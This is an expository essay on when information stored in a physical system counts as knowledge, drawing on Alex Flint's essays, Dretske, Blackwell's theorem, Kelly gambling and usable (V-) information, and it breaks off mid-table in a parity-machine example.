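# When stored information counts as knowledge: accessibility relative to a goal

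## Stored information and why it is not yet knowledge

A physical system stores information about its surroundings whenever its present state depends on them. The rings of a tree depend on past rainfall, and a computer's memory depends on what passed in front of its camera. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures how strong such a dependence is. When a system also knows the information it stores is a question for epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge. Few people would say that a tree knows what the weather was like in 1850. According to one family of accounts, stored information becomes knowledge when it is accessible, meaning that the system holding it can use it to do something. Whether the system can do so depends on a goal, a purpose or a reader.

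In *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), the independent researcher Alex Flint asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, to claim that knowledge is accumulating in a region inside a closed physical system, and how to test that claim. The system might be a shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside, or a grid in Conway's Game of Life, where cells switch on and off by a fixed rule. Flint wanted to learn what a machine knows by examining its insides, without having to trust its reports. His opening essay, *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge* (2021), says that a definition should cover every entity that exerts goal-directed influence over the future, and that it may not take "agent" or "computer" as a basic notion. The investigator can use only the physical states and the boundary of the region.

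### Measuring stored information

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), measures how uncertain its value is. If X takes the value x with probability p(x), then H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), in bits. When all the values are equally likely, this is just the base-2 logarithm of how many there are, which for 2, 4 or 8 values is also the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions that would pin the value down. Two variables together have a joint entropy H(X,Y). Their mutual information is the gap between the separate entropies and the joint one:

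I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

Suppose an object is in one of 8 equally likely places in the container, and a computer finds it and writes the number of its place into memory. The object's place and the memory each have an entropy of 3 bits. Their joint entropy is also 3 bits, because either one determines the other, so their mutual information is 3 + 3 − 3 = 3 bits. If the computer instead wrote a random number from 1 to 8, all 64 pairs would be equally likely, the joint entropy would be 6 bits, and the mutual information would be zero. If it recorded only which half of the container the object was in, the mutual information would be 1 bit.

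The computer's choice of code doesn't change how much information its memory shares with the place. If it wrote 8 for place 1, 7 for place 2 and so on, the two would still share 3 bits. This appealed to Flint, who had already given up on defining knowledge as a resemblance between a map and its territory, because a string of zeros and ones in a computer looks nothing like the room it describes.

None of this can be computed from a single snapshot. An investigator who opens the container once and finds the object in place 5 and a 5 in memory would have found the same thing if the memory were stuck at 5. To tell a working memory from a stuck one, the investigator has to set up the container many times, with the object in different places, and tabulate how often each pair of states occurs. Stored information is therefore relative to a distribution over runs. Chloe Thompson, in a comment on Flint's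 opening essay, suggested a measure that would work on one case: K(x) − K(x|r), where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the fact x, and K(x|r) is the length of the shortest one that does so given the state r of the region as input. On this measure, a dot that lands on the right spot of a map by chance would count as information. Thompson soon doubted that the measure answered Flint, because the length of a program leaves out how much time and memory it takes to run. She also noted that the measure's average comes close to ordinary mutual information.

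### Knowledge as belief that information causes

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), which summarises his 1981 book, defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. It restricts the definition to what people and animals learn about particular things by perceiving them. Jaeger (2004) counts the theory among the most influential externalist theories, which do not require a knower to have reasons available. For Dretske, a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. He requires a probability of 1 because a lower threshold can fail when signals form a chain. If C makes B 91 per cent probable and B makes A 91 per cent probable, A may be only 83 per cent probable given C. With a threshold of 90 per cent, C would then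 carry the information that B, and B the information that A, but C would not carry the information that A. Dretske's notion is stricter than mutual information, which averages over all the signals a source might send, because it applies to each particular signal.

Information alone does not amount to knowledge for Dretske either, because it has to cause a belief in the right way. Suppose a friend has agreed to knock three times quickly, pause, and knock three times again. The belief that the friend has arrived is knowledge if that pattern causes it, but not if any knock would have caused it and someone else might have been at the door. Beliefs, together with desires and fears, help to determine behaviour; Dretske, acknowledging the philosopher David Armstrong, describes beliefs as having "a hand on the steering wheel". Dretske (1984), in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*, goes further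 and calls an organism's cognitive system a control mechanism whose function is to initiate, adjust and, if necessary, suppress behaviour. The theory therefore already connected knowing with doing, but it did so through belief, a notion that Flint could not take for granted when he looked at an unfamiliar machine.

Dretske's definition excludes false information, since a signal cannot make a falsehood certain. Floridi (2010), in *Semantic information and the network theory of account*, agrees with him and Paul Grice, and names Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Rudolf Carnap and Keith Devlin as opponents. Mutual information is neutral in this dispute because it does not measure truth. If someone reads the reversed memory described above as a plain list of places, every entry is false, but the memory still shares 3 bits with the facts. Conversely, Floridi holds that a person who looks at a watch that stopped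 exactly twelve hours ago is informed of the right time without knowing it, though over many glances at different hours, the stopped watch and the time share no mutual information.

### The computer and its case

The simplest proposal, that knowledge accumulates in a region when its mutual information with its surroundings increases, is too broad. It applies to the computer that finds the object, but also to the metal case around the computer. Photons bounce off the object into the camera and onto the case, where each may excite an electron or break a chemical bond. Over time these tiny changes come to depend on where the object is, so an investigator with access to every microscopic detail could find high mutual information between the case and the object's position. In Flint's larger-scale version of this example, photons from the Earth leave traces of human affairs on an orbiting rock,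 but nobody would say the rock is learning about us.

One commenter on the opening essay, duck_master, accepted the result, holding that the rock in its full quantum detail does know about human affairs, while the same rock as an ordinary macroscopic object does not. Another commenter, TAG, asked how knowledge could then ever be absent. The reply was that knowledge of a particular fact can be absent when nothing connects the thing with the fact. This position is consistent, but a definition that credits rocks with knowledge does not explain why Flint would be only mildly worried to find that his robot vacuum cleaner had stored videos of people, and much more worried to find that it had worked out their psychology and could act on it.

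Another response is to deny that the case has much mutual information with the object. The argument rests on the one-time pad, a cipher that combines each bit A of a message with a random bit B of a key. The encrypted bit is C = A xor B, which is 1 if A and B differ and 0 if they match. If B comes from a fair coin and is independent of A, then C is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever A is, so I(A;C) = 0. But anyone who has both B and C can recover A exactly. In the analogy, A is the position of the object, B is everything else that affects the case, such as heat, stray light and the earlier state of the metal, and C is the imprint. If B varies widely and unpredictably, the imprint by itself may carry no information about the position.

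The mathematics is right, and it fairly corrects the claim that every stray photon adds to the total. But an engineer would naturally doubt that it rules out the case, because ordinary noise hides much less than a key does. Suppose that 10,000 spots on the case each register whether the object is on the left or the right, and that each is wrong 49 per cent of the time, independently of the others. One spot carries about 0.0003 bits, yet a majority vote over all of them is right about 98 per cent of the time. Independent noise weakens each trace but leaves the total largely intact, so the repair works only where the disturbances happen to scramble the traces together, as a key would.

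Whether the imprint is informative also depends on what the investigator allows to vary. It is informative if the lighting and temperature are the same in every run, but may not be if they change freely. Chater (1989), in *Information and Information Processing*, a doctoral thesis on Dretske, argues that all informational properties hold only relative to an idealisation, a choice of which states are possible and how probable each one is. Chater thinks Dretske went wrong by overlooking this. Dretske does admit something close to it. When he works out what a meter's pointer conveys, he treats the stiffness of its spring as fixed, and he grants that deciding what to treat as fixed is partly pragmatic. That makes it harder to regard information as a property of the region itself.

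Another difficulty with the pad is that a region containing both B and C would have complete mutual information with the message, even if nothing in the region ever combined the two. Floridi describes a similar case, in which a messenger carries an encrypted text she does not understand. He writes that people can reasonably disagree about whether she holds the information in the text, but that she would have to understand it to know it. Adding noise to the distribution can lower the amount of information in a region, but it cannot show whether the region can use what remains.

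### Coarser measurement and digital layers

Another possible fix is to measure less precisely. The imprint on the case consists of tiny differences between electrons and bonds, so coarser measurements should no longer detect it. They should still detect the record in the computer's memory, because many arrangements of electrons count as the same stored bit. This approach gets the example right but gives no reason to choose one level of detail over another. Size cannot be the criterion, because the genome stores its information in small groups of atoms, and a large dent in the computer's case may be of no use to anything.

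Flint's third essay on the definition of knowledge, *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, also from 2021, proposes a criterion based on how a system changes. A digital abstraction layer is a way of grouping all the detailed physical configurations of a system so that knowing which group the system is in now is enough to predict which group it will be in next. A computer has such a layer because someone who knows which memory cells are "high" and which are "low" can work out the next instruction and its effect without knowing where the individual electrons are. Most groupings lack this property. In the Game of Life, for instance, knowing only whether each row has an odd or even number of live cells is not enough to predict whether the next count will be odd or even.

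Flint then considers defining knowledge as mutual information between the groups in such a layer and the detailed configuration of the whole system. This definition includes the computer's memory and the genome, where four possible bases give 2 bits at each position, and excludes the damage that photons do to the computer's case. It also improves on simply blurring the measurement, because the system's own behaviour determines the level of detail, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

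He hoped mutual information would explain self-knowledge as well. A computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor is plainly learning something about itself. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is H(X) + H(X) − H(X) = H(X), its own entropy. This holds for a rock as well as a computer, so by this measure a rock is a perfect map of itself. The value can change only if the spread of possible states changes, which doesn't depend on whether the computer has finished its diagram.

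Digital layers do not remove the problem. A reader of the essay pointed out that the detailed configuration always determines the group, so the mutual information between them is just the entropy of the group. Flint agreed that he had overlooked this. If a blank memory fills with random digits, its mutual information with the detailed state of the whole machine rises by one bit for each random bit, even though the machine has learned nothing. A better measure for this example compares the memory with the processor and leaves the memory out of the second term, so that random digits score zero and an accurate diagram scores well. This seems to answer the counterexample, but it requires specifying in advance which part has the knowledge and which part that knowledge is about.

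### Recordings and models

No choice of parts helps with the last counterexample. One computer stores every image from its camera. A second uses the same images to build a model of the room or the people in it, then deletes the images. The second seems to have gained some knowledge, or at least not to have lost any. But if D is the recording, W the world and M a model computed from D alone, then I(M;W) cannot exceed I(D;W), by the data-processing inequality. Keeping the recording alongside the model does not raise the total either, because the model adds no new observations. Rohin Shah, summarising the essays in a comment, wrote that by this measure a video camera that records constantly would accumulate far more knowledge than a human, even though the human is much better at building models and acting on them.

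Dretske (1981) argues that a system has not classified or recognised anything until it discards some of the information it receives. His chapter *Sensation and Perception* describes a speedometer that registers any of 100 equally likely speeds, from 0 to 99 miles an hour, and so carries about 6.65 bits. It feeds a device that sounds one of four tones to tell a learner driver which gear to use: the lowest for speeds up to 14, the next from 15 to 24, the third from 25 to 49 and the highest from 50. The third tone narrows the 100 possible speeds to 25, so it carries only 2 bits, and the rest of the speedometer's information is lost. The device now treats 32 and 43 miles an hour as the same. In Dretske's account, perception delivers information to a unit that extracts what is pertinent "for purposes of modifying output".

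His example of learning applies the same point to people. A child with sharp eyes may take in more information from a daffodil than her short-sighted teacher does, but only the teacher knows that it is a daffodil. The child needs to learn to pick out, from what she already sees, the information that identifies the flower as a daffodil, and she doesn't need a magnifying glass for that. Chater builds on this by describing information processing in general as turning information from an unusable form into a usable one.

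Most ways of discarding information, however, achieve nothing. If the tone in Dretske's device depended instead on the remainder when the speed is divided by four, each tone would cover exactly 25 speeds, and the mutual information between speed and tone would be 2 bits. For the original device, the average over all four tones is only about 1.74 bits. The altered device would therefore preserve more information about the speed, but it would be useless for changing gear. The original tones are better because of the job the driver has to do, which is not part of the mutual information calculation.

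Simplicity does not explain the difference either. In the exchange under the opening essay, duck_master suggested that a thing has actionable knowledge of a fact if it contains a simple enough representation of it. Flint replied by comparing a piece of wood, into which somebody has carved the path of the moon over many nights, with a textbook of Newtonian mechanics. The carving is very simple, but the textbook lets a reader act in ways the carving does not, even though it may be a computer file in a complicated format.

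Flint concluded that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient. The container with eight places shows why it is necessary. If the memory shares no mutual information with the object's position, a search that relies on the memory alone will go to the right place one time in eight, whatever the computer does with the memory's contents. The counterexamples show why information is not sufficient. The case has information, the rock has information about itself, and the camera has more information than the model does. Flint's diagnosis is that they lack information in a useful and accessible form, by which he means information that can guide action towards a goal.

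## Accessibility as help in reaching a goal

In a comment on Flint's essay about mutual information, one reader proposed keeping mutual information as the most basic kind of knowledge and then adding goals. On this proposal, any object knows about an event, in a minimal sense, if the two share information, so the rock and the computer's case know things. The commenter treated a goal as a predicate, a condition that each outcome either meets or fails. An object learns for a goal if experience tends to increase the measure (the size or probability) of the set of situations in which it reaches that goal. Information that an object gains is accessible with respect to a goal if it increases the object's ability to pursue that goal.

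The commenter pictured the goal as active inside the agent, along with a translation system that unpacks the information into whatever the goal requires. A sleeping person may lack such a system for some of the information in their body. A nearby event can slightly rearrange the sleeper's cells, so that the cells share information with the event, but if the sleeper never notices, the information doesn't help with any significant goal. The goal has to be significant because anyone could invent one that the rearranged cells happen to meet, and it is hard to say what may count as a goal. The commenter applied the idea even to a screw, which would know how to fit its hole, and admitted that the mathematics was vague.

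### A notebook and four doors

A small game makes the proposal exact. A prize is behind one of four doors, each equally likely, and a notebook contains the number of the right door, so the notebook and the prize's position share 2 bits of information. The player's goal is to find the prize by opening only one door. A player who can read the notebook always succeeds. To measure how much of this success comes from the information, we replace the number in the notebook with one drawn at random from 1 to 4 and change nothing else. The player still follows the notebook but now succeeds one time in four. The gain from the information is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

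This is a scrambled comparison. In general, let X be the facts, R the record and π the rule by which the agent chooses an action after looking at the record. Let R′ be a scrambled record, which has the same distribution as R but is independent of X. Then

gain = P(goal met when the agent follows π(R)) − P(goal met when the agent follows π(R′))

A player who cannot read the notation has to guess, and succeeds a quarter of the time with either notebook, so the gain is 0. If the player learns the notation, the gain rises to 0.75, though the notebook still contains the same 2 bits. This learning improves the translation system without adding to the store, much as the child in Dretske's example learns to recognise a daffodil she could already see.

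Another player has misunderstood the instructions and always opens the door after the one in the notebook, going from door 4 back to door 1. This player never finds the prize with the true notebook and finds it a quarter of the time with a scrambled one, so the gain is −0.25. The information determines which door the player opens, and an observer who saw that door could work out exactly where the prize was, but the information doesn't help the player reach the goal. If there were a tiger behind the door instead of a prize, and the goal were to avoid it, the same habit would help. The player would be safe every time with the true notebook and three times in four with a scrambled one, a gain of 0.25.

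Comparing how well the player does with the real notebook and with a scrambled one is more reliable than comparing how well they do before and after getting the notebook. Suppose the goal is to survive a cold night, and the player burns the notebook for warmth. The player gained 2 bits along with the notebook, and the notebook helped, so a before-and-after test would count the information as accessible for keeping warm. The scrambled comparison correctly does not, because a notebook with the wrong number in it burns equally well. A scrambled notebook also makes a better comparison than a blank one, because a player who finds an empty page may start listening at the doors, and then the two cases differ in more than the information.

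Scrambling a record that is independent of the facts usually makes no difference. This agrees with Flint's view that information is necessary for knowledge, but there is an exception. Suppose the writer of the notebook added a secret random shift to the door number, again counting past door 4 to door 1, and the player has memorised the shift. As with the one-time pad, the notebook alone shares no information with the prize's position. The player still finds the prize every time, but only a quarter of the time if someone scrambles the notebook. Measuring the record alone can therefore miss information that is fully accessible.

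### The value of information

Decision theory has a standard way of pricing information, which is to compare the best that an agent could do with it and the best that the agent could do without it. If u(a,X) is the payoff from taking action a when the facts are X, then

value of information = E[max E(u(a,X) | R)] − max E(u(a,X))

where each maximum is over the available actions, and the outer E averages over what the record might contain. With a payoff of 1 for the prize and 0 otherwise, the notebook is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, the same as the reader's gain.

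If the notebook instead contained 3 bits about weather unconnected with the prize, it wouldn't help any player choose a door, however skilled they were. But the door number would help the player who can't read the notation if they learned to read it. The weather report, rather than the door number, might be useful for deciding whether to take an umbrella.

The formula can never give a negative value, because an agent who makes the best use of a record can always ignore it. A comment by johnswentworth on Flint's *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021) explains why in terms of constraints. An agent chooses an action for every way the world could be, but has to choose the same action in any two worlds it cannot tell apart. A medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to work both in the same way. If somebody hands the smith a piece of paper with a different symbol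 for each kind, the constraint disappears. Removing a constraint cannot make the best available plan worse. In the game with doors, a player without the notebook has only 4 plans, one for each door. A player with the notebook has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, since each position of the prize can have its own response. The extra plans include the perfect one, but also always opening the next door, so the player can still choose a worse plan than before.

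The value of information and the scrambled comparison can disagree even for a perfect reader. Suppose the prize is behind door 1 on 70 per cent of occasions and behind each of the other three doors on 10 per cent. Without a notebook, the best plan is to open door 1 every time, which succeeds with probability 0.7. An accurate notebook raises this to 1, so the value of its information is 0.3. A scrambled notebook contains a number drawn with the same frequencies but independently of the prize. A player who trusts it succeeds with probability 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52, so the gain by the scrambled comparison is 0.48. The two measures differ by 0.18 because trusting a scrambled notebook is worse than having no notebook. The scrambled comparison measures how much an agent's success depends on the record being right, while the value of information measures how much better off an ideal agent is for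 having the record. The scrambled comparison seems better for finding out whether an actual agent is using what it has stored, because it leaves the agent's habits as they are.

### Signals that are better for every decision

The value of a signal depends on the decision, but some signals are at least as good as others for every decision. The mathematician David Blackwell showed in 1951 when this is the case. His theorem treats a signal as a channel, a table that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. Channel B is a garbling of channel A if someone who has only A's messages could produce B's messages from them, perhaps with the help of random noise. For example, a notebook that contains only "doors 1 and 2" or "doors 3 and 4" is a garbling of the full notebook, because anyone could write the vaguer entry by looking at the exact one. Blackwell's theorem states that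 A is at least as good as B for every decision, whatever the payoffs and the prior probabilities, if and only if B is a garbling of A. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) explains that "at least as good" refers to the greatest reward that a rational agent can expect when using each channel.

One direction is easy because, as Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, an agent with the better channel can garble its messages and then do whatever they would have done with the worse one. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves the converse, which is harder, by considering all the patterns of behaviour that a channel makes possible, where a pattern specifies how often each action occurs in each state. These patterns form a convex set. If a second channel is not a garbling of the first, it allows some pattern outside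 this set, and a flat surface separates that pattern from the set. The coefficients of the surface can serve as payoffs in a decision where the second channel does strictly better.

The theorem raises a problem for Flint's comparison of a recording with a model. A model computed from a recording alone is a garbling of it, so an ideal agent would do at least as well with the recording, whatever the goal. The model is plainly more useful to most people, but that must be because they are not ideal agents and cannot do all the calculations themselves. Adding a goal is therefore not enough to explain why a model is useful.

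Many pairs of signals are not comparable in Blackwell's sense. A notebook that shows whether the prize is behind doors 1 and 2 or doors 3 and 4 contains 1 bit, and so does a notebook that shows whether the door's number is odd or even, but neither can be worked out from the other. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) describes Blackwell's order as quite demanding for this reason. It proposes a weaker order, which for two possible states depends only on the most extreme beliefs that each signal can produce. Another response is to consider fewer decisions. The Lehmann order, which *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) compares with Blackwell's, covers decisions in which states and actions can both be ordered from low to high and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. Storing food for a winter of unknown length is such a decision. The Lehmann order ranks more pairs of signals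 than Blackwell's because it compares them only on decisions of this kind.

A garbling never has more mutual information with the facts than the original does, by the data-processing inequality. But a signal with more mutual information may still be less useful, and an example in the paper by Rauh and colleagues shows by how much. Put in terms of a prize, the prize is in the left box with probability 3/8, in the right box with probability 1/4, and in neither with probability 3/8. The player may open one box after looking at a light, which is either red or blue:

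- The red light is always on if the prize is in the right box, and is on a third of the time otherwise.
- The blue light is always on if the prize is in the right box, on two-thirds of the time if it is in the left box, and always off if there is no prize.

The blue light shares about 0.66 bits with the state of the boxes and the red light about 0.31. With the red light, the best plan is to open the right box if the light is on and the left box if it is off, which wins half the time. With the blue light, no plan wins more than 3/8 of the time, and a player can win that often by ignoring both lights and always opening the left box. Much of the blue light's information is about whether there is a prize, and if there isn't, it makes no difference which box the player opens. Unlike the weather report, the blue light carries information about where the prize is, but even a perfect reader cannot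 use it to win more often.

The red light does not distinguish between an empty pair of boxes and a prize on the left. Blurring that distinction before operating the blue light would produce the same signal as the red light. Discarding information about the boxes before producing a signal can therefore make the signal better for a particular purpose, even though discarding part of the signal afterwards never helps an ideal agent.

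### Gambling, where bits and gains agree

Mutual information is exactly the right measure for one well-known goal, which is to make wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets. John Kelly studied this goal in 1956, using the example of a gambler who bets on horse races. Suppose a bookmaker takes bets on the four doors and returns four times the stake on the right one. In each round, the gambler divides all their money among the doors. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm of the factor by which the money is multiplied in each round. With logarithms to base 2, a growth rate of 1 means that the money doubles every round.

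Without a notebook, the gambler's best strategy is to bet a quarter of the money on each door, which returns the full amount. With the full notebook, the gambler bets everything on the right door and quadruples the money, so the growth rate is 2, equal to the notebook's 2 bits. If the notebook contains only the correct pair of doors, it carries 1 bit, and the gambler bets half on each of the two doors and doubles the money, a growth rate of 1. Each bit therefore lets Kelly's gambler double the money once. In the original game, where only finding the prize counted, the two bits differed in value. The correct pair of doors raised the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, and the remaining bit raised it from 0.5 to 1.

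The agreement also holds when the notebook is unreliable. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time and, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the other doors. It then carries about 0.64 bits. The gambler does best by betting in proportion to the probabilities, with 70 per cent on the door in the notebook and 10 per cent on each of the others. The growth rate is 0.7 log₂ 2.8 + 0.3 log₂ 0.4, which is also about 0.64. *Analogy Between Gambling and Measurement-Based Work Extraction* (2014) shows that, in general, a gambler facing fair odds earns nothing without side information, and that with it the greatest possible growth rate is I(X;Y), the mutual information between the winner and the side information.

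In a round when this notebook is wrong, the gambler keeps only 40 per cent of their money. But *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) notes that a gambler who follows Kelly's rule never goes bust, because they leave a horse without a bet only if their information completely rules it out. Someone with the same 0.64 bits who bet everything on the door in the notebook would lose all their money the first time it was wrong.

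The size of such losses is also known. *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments* (2022) derives a formula for a gambler who bets in any proportions at all:

growth rate = I(X;R) − the average of D(P(X|R) ‖ b(X|R))

Here b(X|R) is the share of the money that the gambler bets on each outcome after seeing the record, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how far these shares are from the true probabilities. It is zero only if they match. A gambler who thinks the notebook is right 90 per cent of the time, and bets accordingly, has a growth rate of about 0.42 instead of 0.64. One who thinks it is right 97 per cent of the time slowly loses money. If a gambler can't read the notebook and bets evenly, the divergence term cancels the whole 0.64 bits, and their money neither grows nor shrinks. In this setting the formula separates the information in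 the record from the part that the agent fails to turn into gain.

How fast a gambler's money grows also depends on what the bookmaker knows. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) shows that, without side information, the growth rate is the divergence of the bookmaker's estimate from the true probabilities minus the divergence of the gambler's estimate from them. A gambler can therefore make money from a mediocre estimate if the bookmaker's is worse. The paper also treats Kelly's race as a special case of a model of growing cells, the case where only one type of cell can grow in each environment. The goal therefore need not involve money or deliberate choice.

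Information also has to arrive in time. If the prize's position is independent from one round to the next and the notebook always contains the previous round's answer, then over 100 rounds the series of entries shares 198 bits with the series of positions. But a gambler who gets one entry per round can't make any money from them. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (2008) therefore replaces mutual information with directed information, which counts only what the entries received so far reveal about the current round beyond what the earlier rounds' results reveal. Mutual information is the right measure again if the gambler knows the whole series of entries in advance.

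Kelly's result gives mutual information a practical meaning, but only under conditions that few goals satisfy. The gambler has to be able to divide their bets as finely as they like and care about the logarithm of their wealth. The traces on Flint's computer case would increase a gambler's wealth only if the gambler could read them.

### Moving the agent instead of the record

In the essay on which johnswentworth commented, Flint tried a different way of connecting knowledge with action. A computer scans the sky for a satellite and has enough power to send it only one message. At the start, the computer has a fairly good chance of finding the satellite wherever it is. As it gathers observations and settles on an estimate of the satellite's position, its chance of success comes to depend on whether that estimate is right. If the satellite were elsewhere, the computer would now do worse than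 if it had just begun. Flint suggested that accumulating knowledge may be a gradual commitment to particular states of the world.

This seems to conflict with the idea that knowledge makes an agent more capable in general. Flint considers someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. This person becomes much better at finding food and housing, but would do worse in a world where search engines gave false answers, and far more physical arrangements of the world have false search engines than accurate ones. If "the measure of situations" in the commenter's definition meant the number of possible arrangements, learning to use a search engine would reduce it and so would not count as learning. The measure has to be a probability that already favours worlds like the actual one.

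Flint then turned the idea into a test in which an agent spends some time in one environment and is suddenly moved to another. The test compares the agent's performance there with how it would have performed if it had been there from the start, and repeats this for many similar environments. The agent has accumulated knowledge of its original environment to the extent that the move systematically makes it perform worse.

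Flint tried the test on two go-karts. One has a camera and a computer that estimates the shape of the next turn and plans for it. If the track changes from a right turn to a left turn just as this kart enters it, the kart has already partly committed to turning right and takes the left turn badly. The other kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its direction a little. It would have hit the wall in a left turn anyway, so the change makes no difference to it. By this test, the first kart has knowledge of the turn and the second has none. Flint then added a hard drive to the second kart to record everything its sensors detected. The kart never uses the recording, so the change still makes no difference, and the test correctly finds no knowledge, whereas mutual information had given the wrong answer.

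For the game with doors, moving the agent is equivalent to scrambling the record. Suppose someone moves the player, with the notebook, to another room where the prize's position is drawn again. The player now succeeds a quarter of the time, but would have succeeded every time with a notebook for the new room, a loss of 0.75. In either test the record and the facts end up independent, so it doesn't matter which was replaced. The player who always opens the next door does better by 0.25 after the move, and the player who can't read the notation does as well as before.

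Outside such simple cases the tests can disagree, because a move separates the whole agent, not just its record, from the environment. If the simpler kart had just bounced off a wall and happened to be pointing right, it might take a sudden left turn worse than usual, and the test would count the direction of its wheels as knowledge. The scrambled comparison avoids this by changing only the contents of the hard drive, but the investigator must already know that the hard drive is the record. Flint wanted to avoid such assumptions, and his test requires only the boundary of the agent and a standard of performance. However, it detects knowledge only through a loss of performance after the move, so it misses knowledge such as Newtonian mechanics, which a person can use equally well in another town.

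### The map that sank with its ship

Flint rejected the test because of a different example. A ship sails along a coast while its crew draws an accurate map. The ship then sinks, and nobody else ever sees the map. Since nobody acted on the map, moving the ship to another coast would not have made anyone's performance worse, so by this test there was no knowledge on board. Flint found this hard to accept, because anyone who had boarded the ship would have seen the map taking shape. He concluded that a definition should allow for knowledge that nobody ever uses, or explain why that is impossible. The scrambled comparison has the same problem if it is based only on what actually happened, since a false map would also have gone down with the ship.

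Charlie Steiner replied that people count the map as knowledge because they expect maps to be legible to somebody. On this view, an investigator who looked only at the positions of the map's atoms would sometimes get odd results, and would need a model of who might read the map. According to another comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint's examples rely on two senses of "containing knowledge". The first is how much knowledge an object contains, whether or not anybody has access to it, and the second is how easily a given agent could extract that knowledge. Flint judged the map by the first and the go-kart's hard drive by the second. But someone could retrieve the hard drive and look at the recording, just as someone could board the ship and look at the map. If the map counts although nobody used it, it seems the recording should count too.

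A further comment proposes a definition that makes the reader explicit. Knowledge about X accumulates in a region R, accessibly for an agent A, to the extent that A can make its behaviour depend on X by observing R and not X itself. In the example, X is the shape of the coast, R is the map and A is a helmsman. The comment first sets out what it would mean for the helmsman to be using the map's knowledge of the coast:

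1. Changing the map would change how he steers.
2. There is a target, such as reaching a certain village on time, which he can reach from a wider range of situations than he could without steering by the map.
3. If he could also see the coast, this would not widen the range much further.
4. If he were not steering by the map, seeing the coast would widen it a lot.

The last two conditions require the map to substitute for the coast. They deal with the burnt notebook differently from how the scrambled comparison does, because knowing where the prize is would not keep anyone warm. But the third condition is probably too strict. With the notebook that is right 70 per cent of the time, seeing the prize would raise the player's chance of success from 0.7 to 1, yet it would be strange to conclude that the player was not using the notebook.

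On this account, knowledge is accessible to the helmsman if he could use it in this sense after only a small change to him or to the map, such as bringing the map aboard. This gives the sensible answer that knowledge was lost with the ship that sank. While the ship was afloat, the crew could have steered home by the map, so the map contained knowledge accessible to them.

The commenter left the definition unfinished because of a problem with goals. A helmsman on the other side of the world has no use for this map, and getting him to use it would mean changing where he wants to go, which is not obviously a small change. A natural repair is to state the goal separately, as the goal-relative definition does, and ask whether he could use the map if he had that goal. He could, because he can already read maps. The go-kart that bumps into walls could not use its recording even if it were given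 the goal of a faster lap, because nothing in its program reads the hard drive. An engineer who takes out the drive can still access the recording, so there is no need to decide whether it is knowledge without specifying whose knowledge it would be.

Even for the engineer, the recording is less convenient than a map of the track, because the engineer first has to work out the shape of the turns from it. The commenter made the same point about a disk with 10,000 hours of video taken from ships. A navigator could eventually work out the coastline from the disk, but would have to steer without knowing the coastline until then. Under the definition, the video is therefore less accessible than a map, though the definition includes no way to measure the work a reader has to do.

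## How much a limited reader can extract

A theory has to limit what the reader can compute to explain why a navigator steers better by a map than by 10,000 hours of video. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) add such a limit to the definition of mutual information, which ordinarily lets the reader use any rule to turn a record into a prediction. They restrict the reader to a chosen set of rules, V, and call the amount of information this reader can extract predictive V-information.

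### Predicting with a limited set of rules

Suppose a reader has to predict Y, such as the position of a prize, from a record X. The reader gives a probability to every possible value of Y. The reader's penalty, called the log loss, is −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability given to the correct value. The log loss is 0 if the reader was certain of the correct value (q = 1) and 1 bit if q was one half, and it grows without limit as q approaches zero.

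The set V is called a predictive family. Each rule f in it gives a probability distribution f[x] when the record is x, and a distribution f[∅] when there is no record. The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the rules in V allow, with or without the record:

H_V(Y) = lowest E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)] over all f in V

H_V(Y|X) = lowest E[−log₂ f[X](Y)] over all f in V

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

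The last line defines V-information. The growth rate of Kelly's gambler also depends on the logarithm of the share placed on the winner. If all the betting rules have to come from V, then I_V(X → Y) is how much the record raises the best growth rate the gambler can reach.

Xu and colleagues put one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If any rule in V can produce a distribution P, V must also contain a rule that produces P whatever the record says, and even without a record. This ensures that V-information is never negative, and that it is zero if the record and Y are independent. Suppose the player who always expects the prize behind the door after the one in the notebook has only one rule, which gives each door 25 per cent without a notebook and, with one, gives 70 per cent to the next door and 10 per cent to each of the others. With an accurate notebook, the player's loss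 rises from 2 bits to log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits, so the V-information would be −1.32. Optional ignorance adds, among others, the rule of giving each door 25 per cent regardless, and the V-information becomes 0.

### Stalnaker's parity machine

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2021), whom *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes, imagines a machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together they determine whether the sum is odd or even, but Stalnaker says the machine has this information only implicitly, because nothing connects A with B. He then adds a third component, C, whose output depends on whether A and B differ. Philosophers disagree about what this example shows about belief, but it is a good test of V-information because it is so simple.

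Here 1 stands for odd and 0 for even, and the four pairs are equally likely. The sum is odd in two of the four cases, so its parity has 1 bit of entropy. The pair determines the parity, so the two have 1 bit of mutual information.

A reader limited to logistic rules computes a score, s = w₀ + w₁A + w₂B, and converts it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−s) that the sum is odd. The reader can choose any weights w₀, w₁ and w₂.

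| A | B | Sum | Score |
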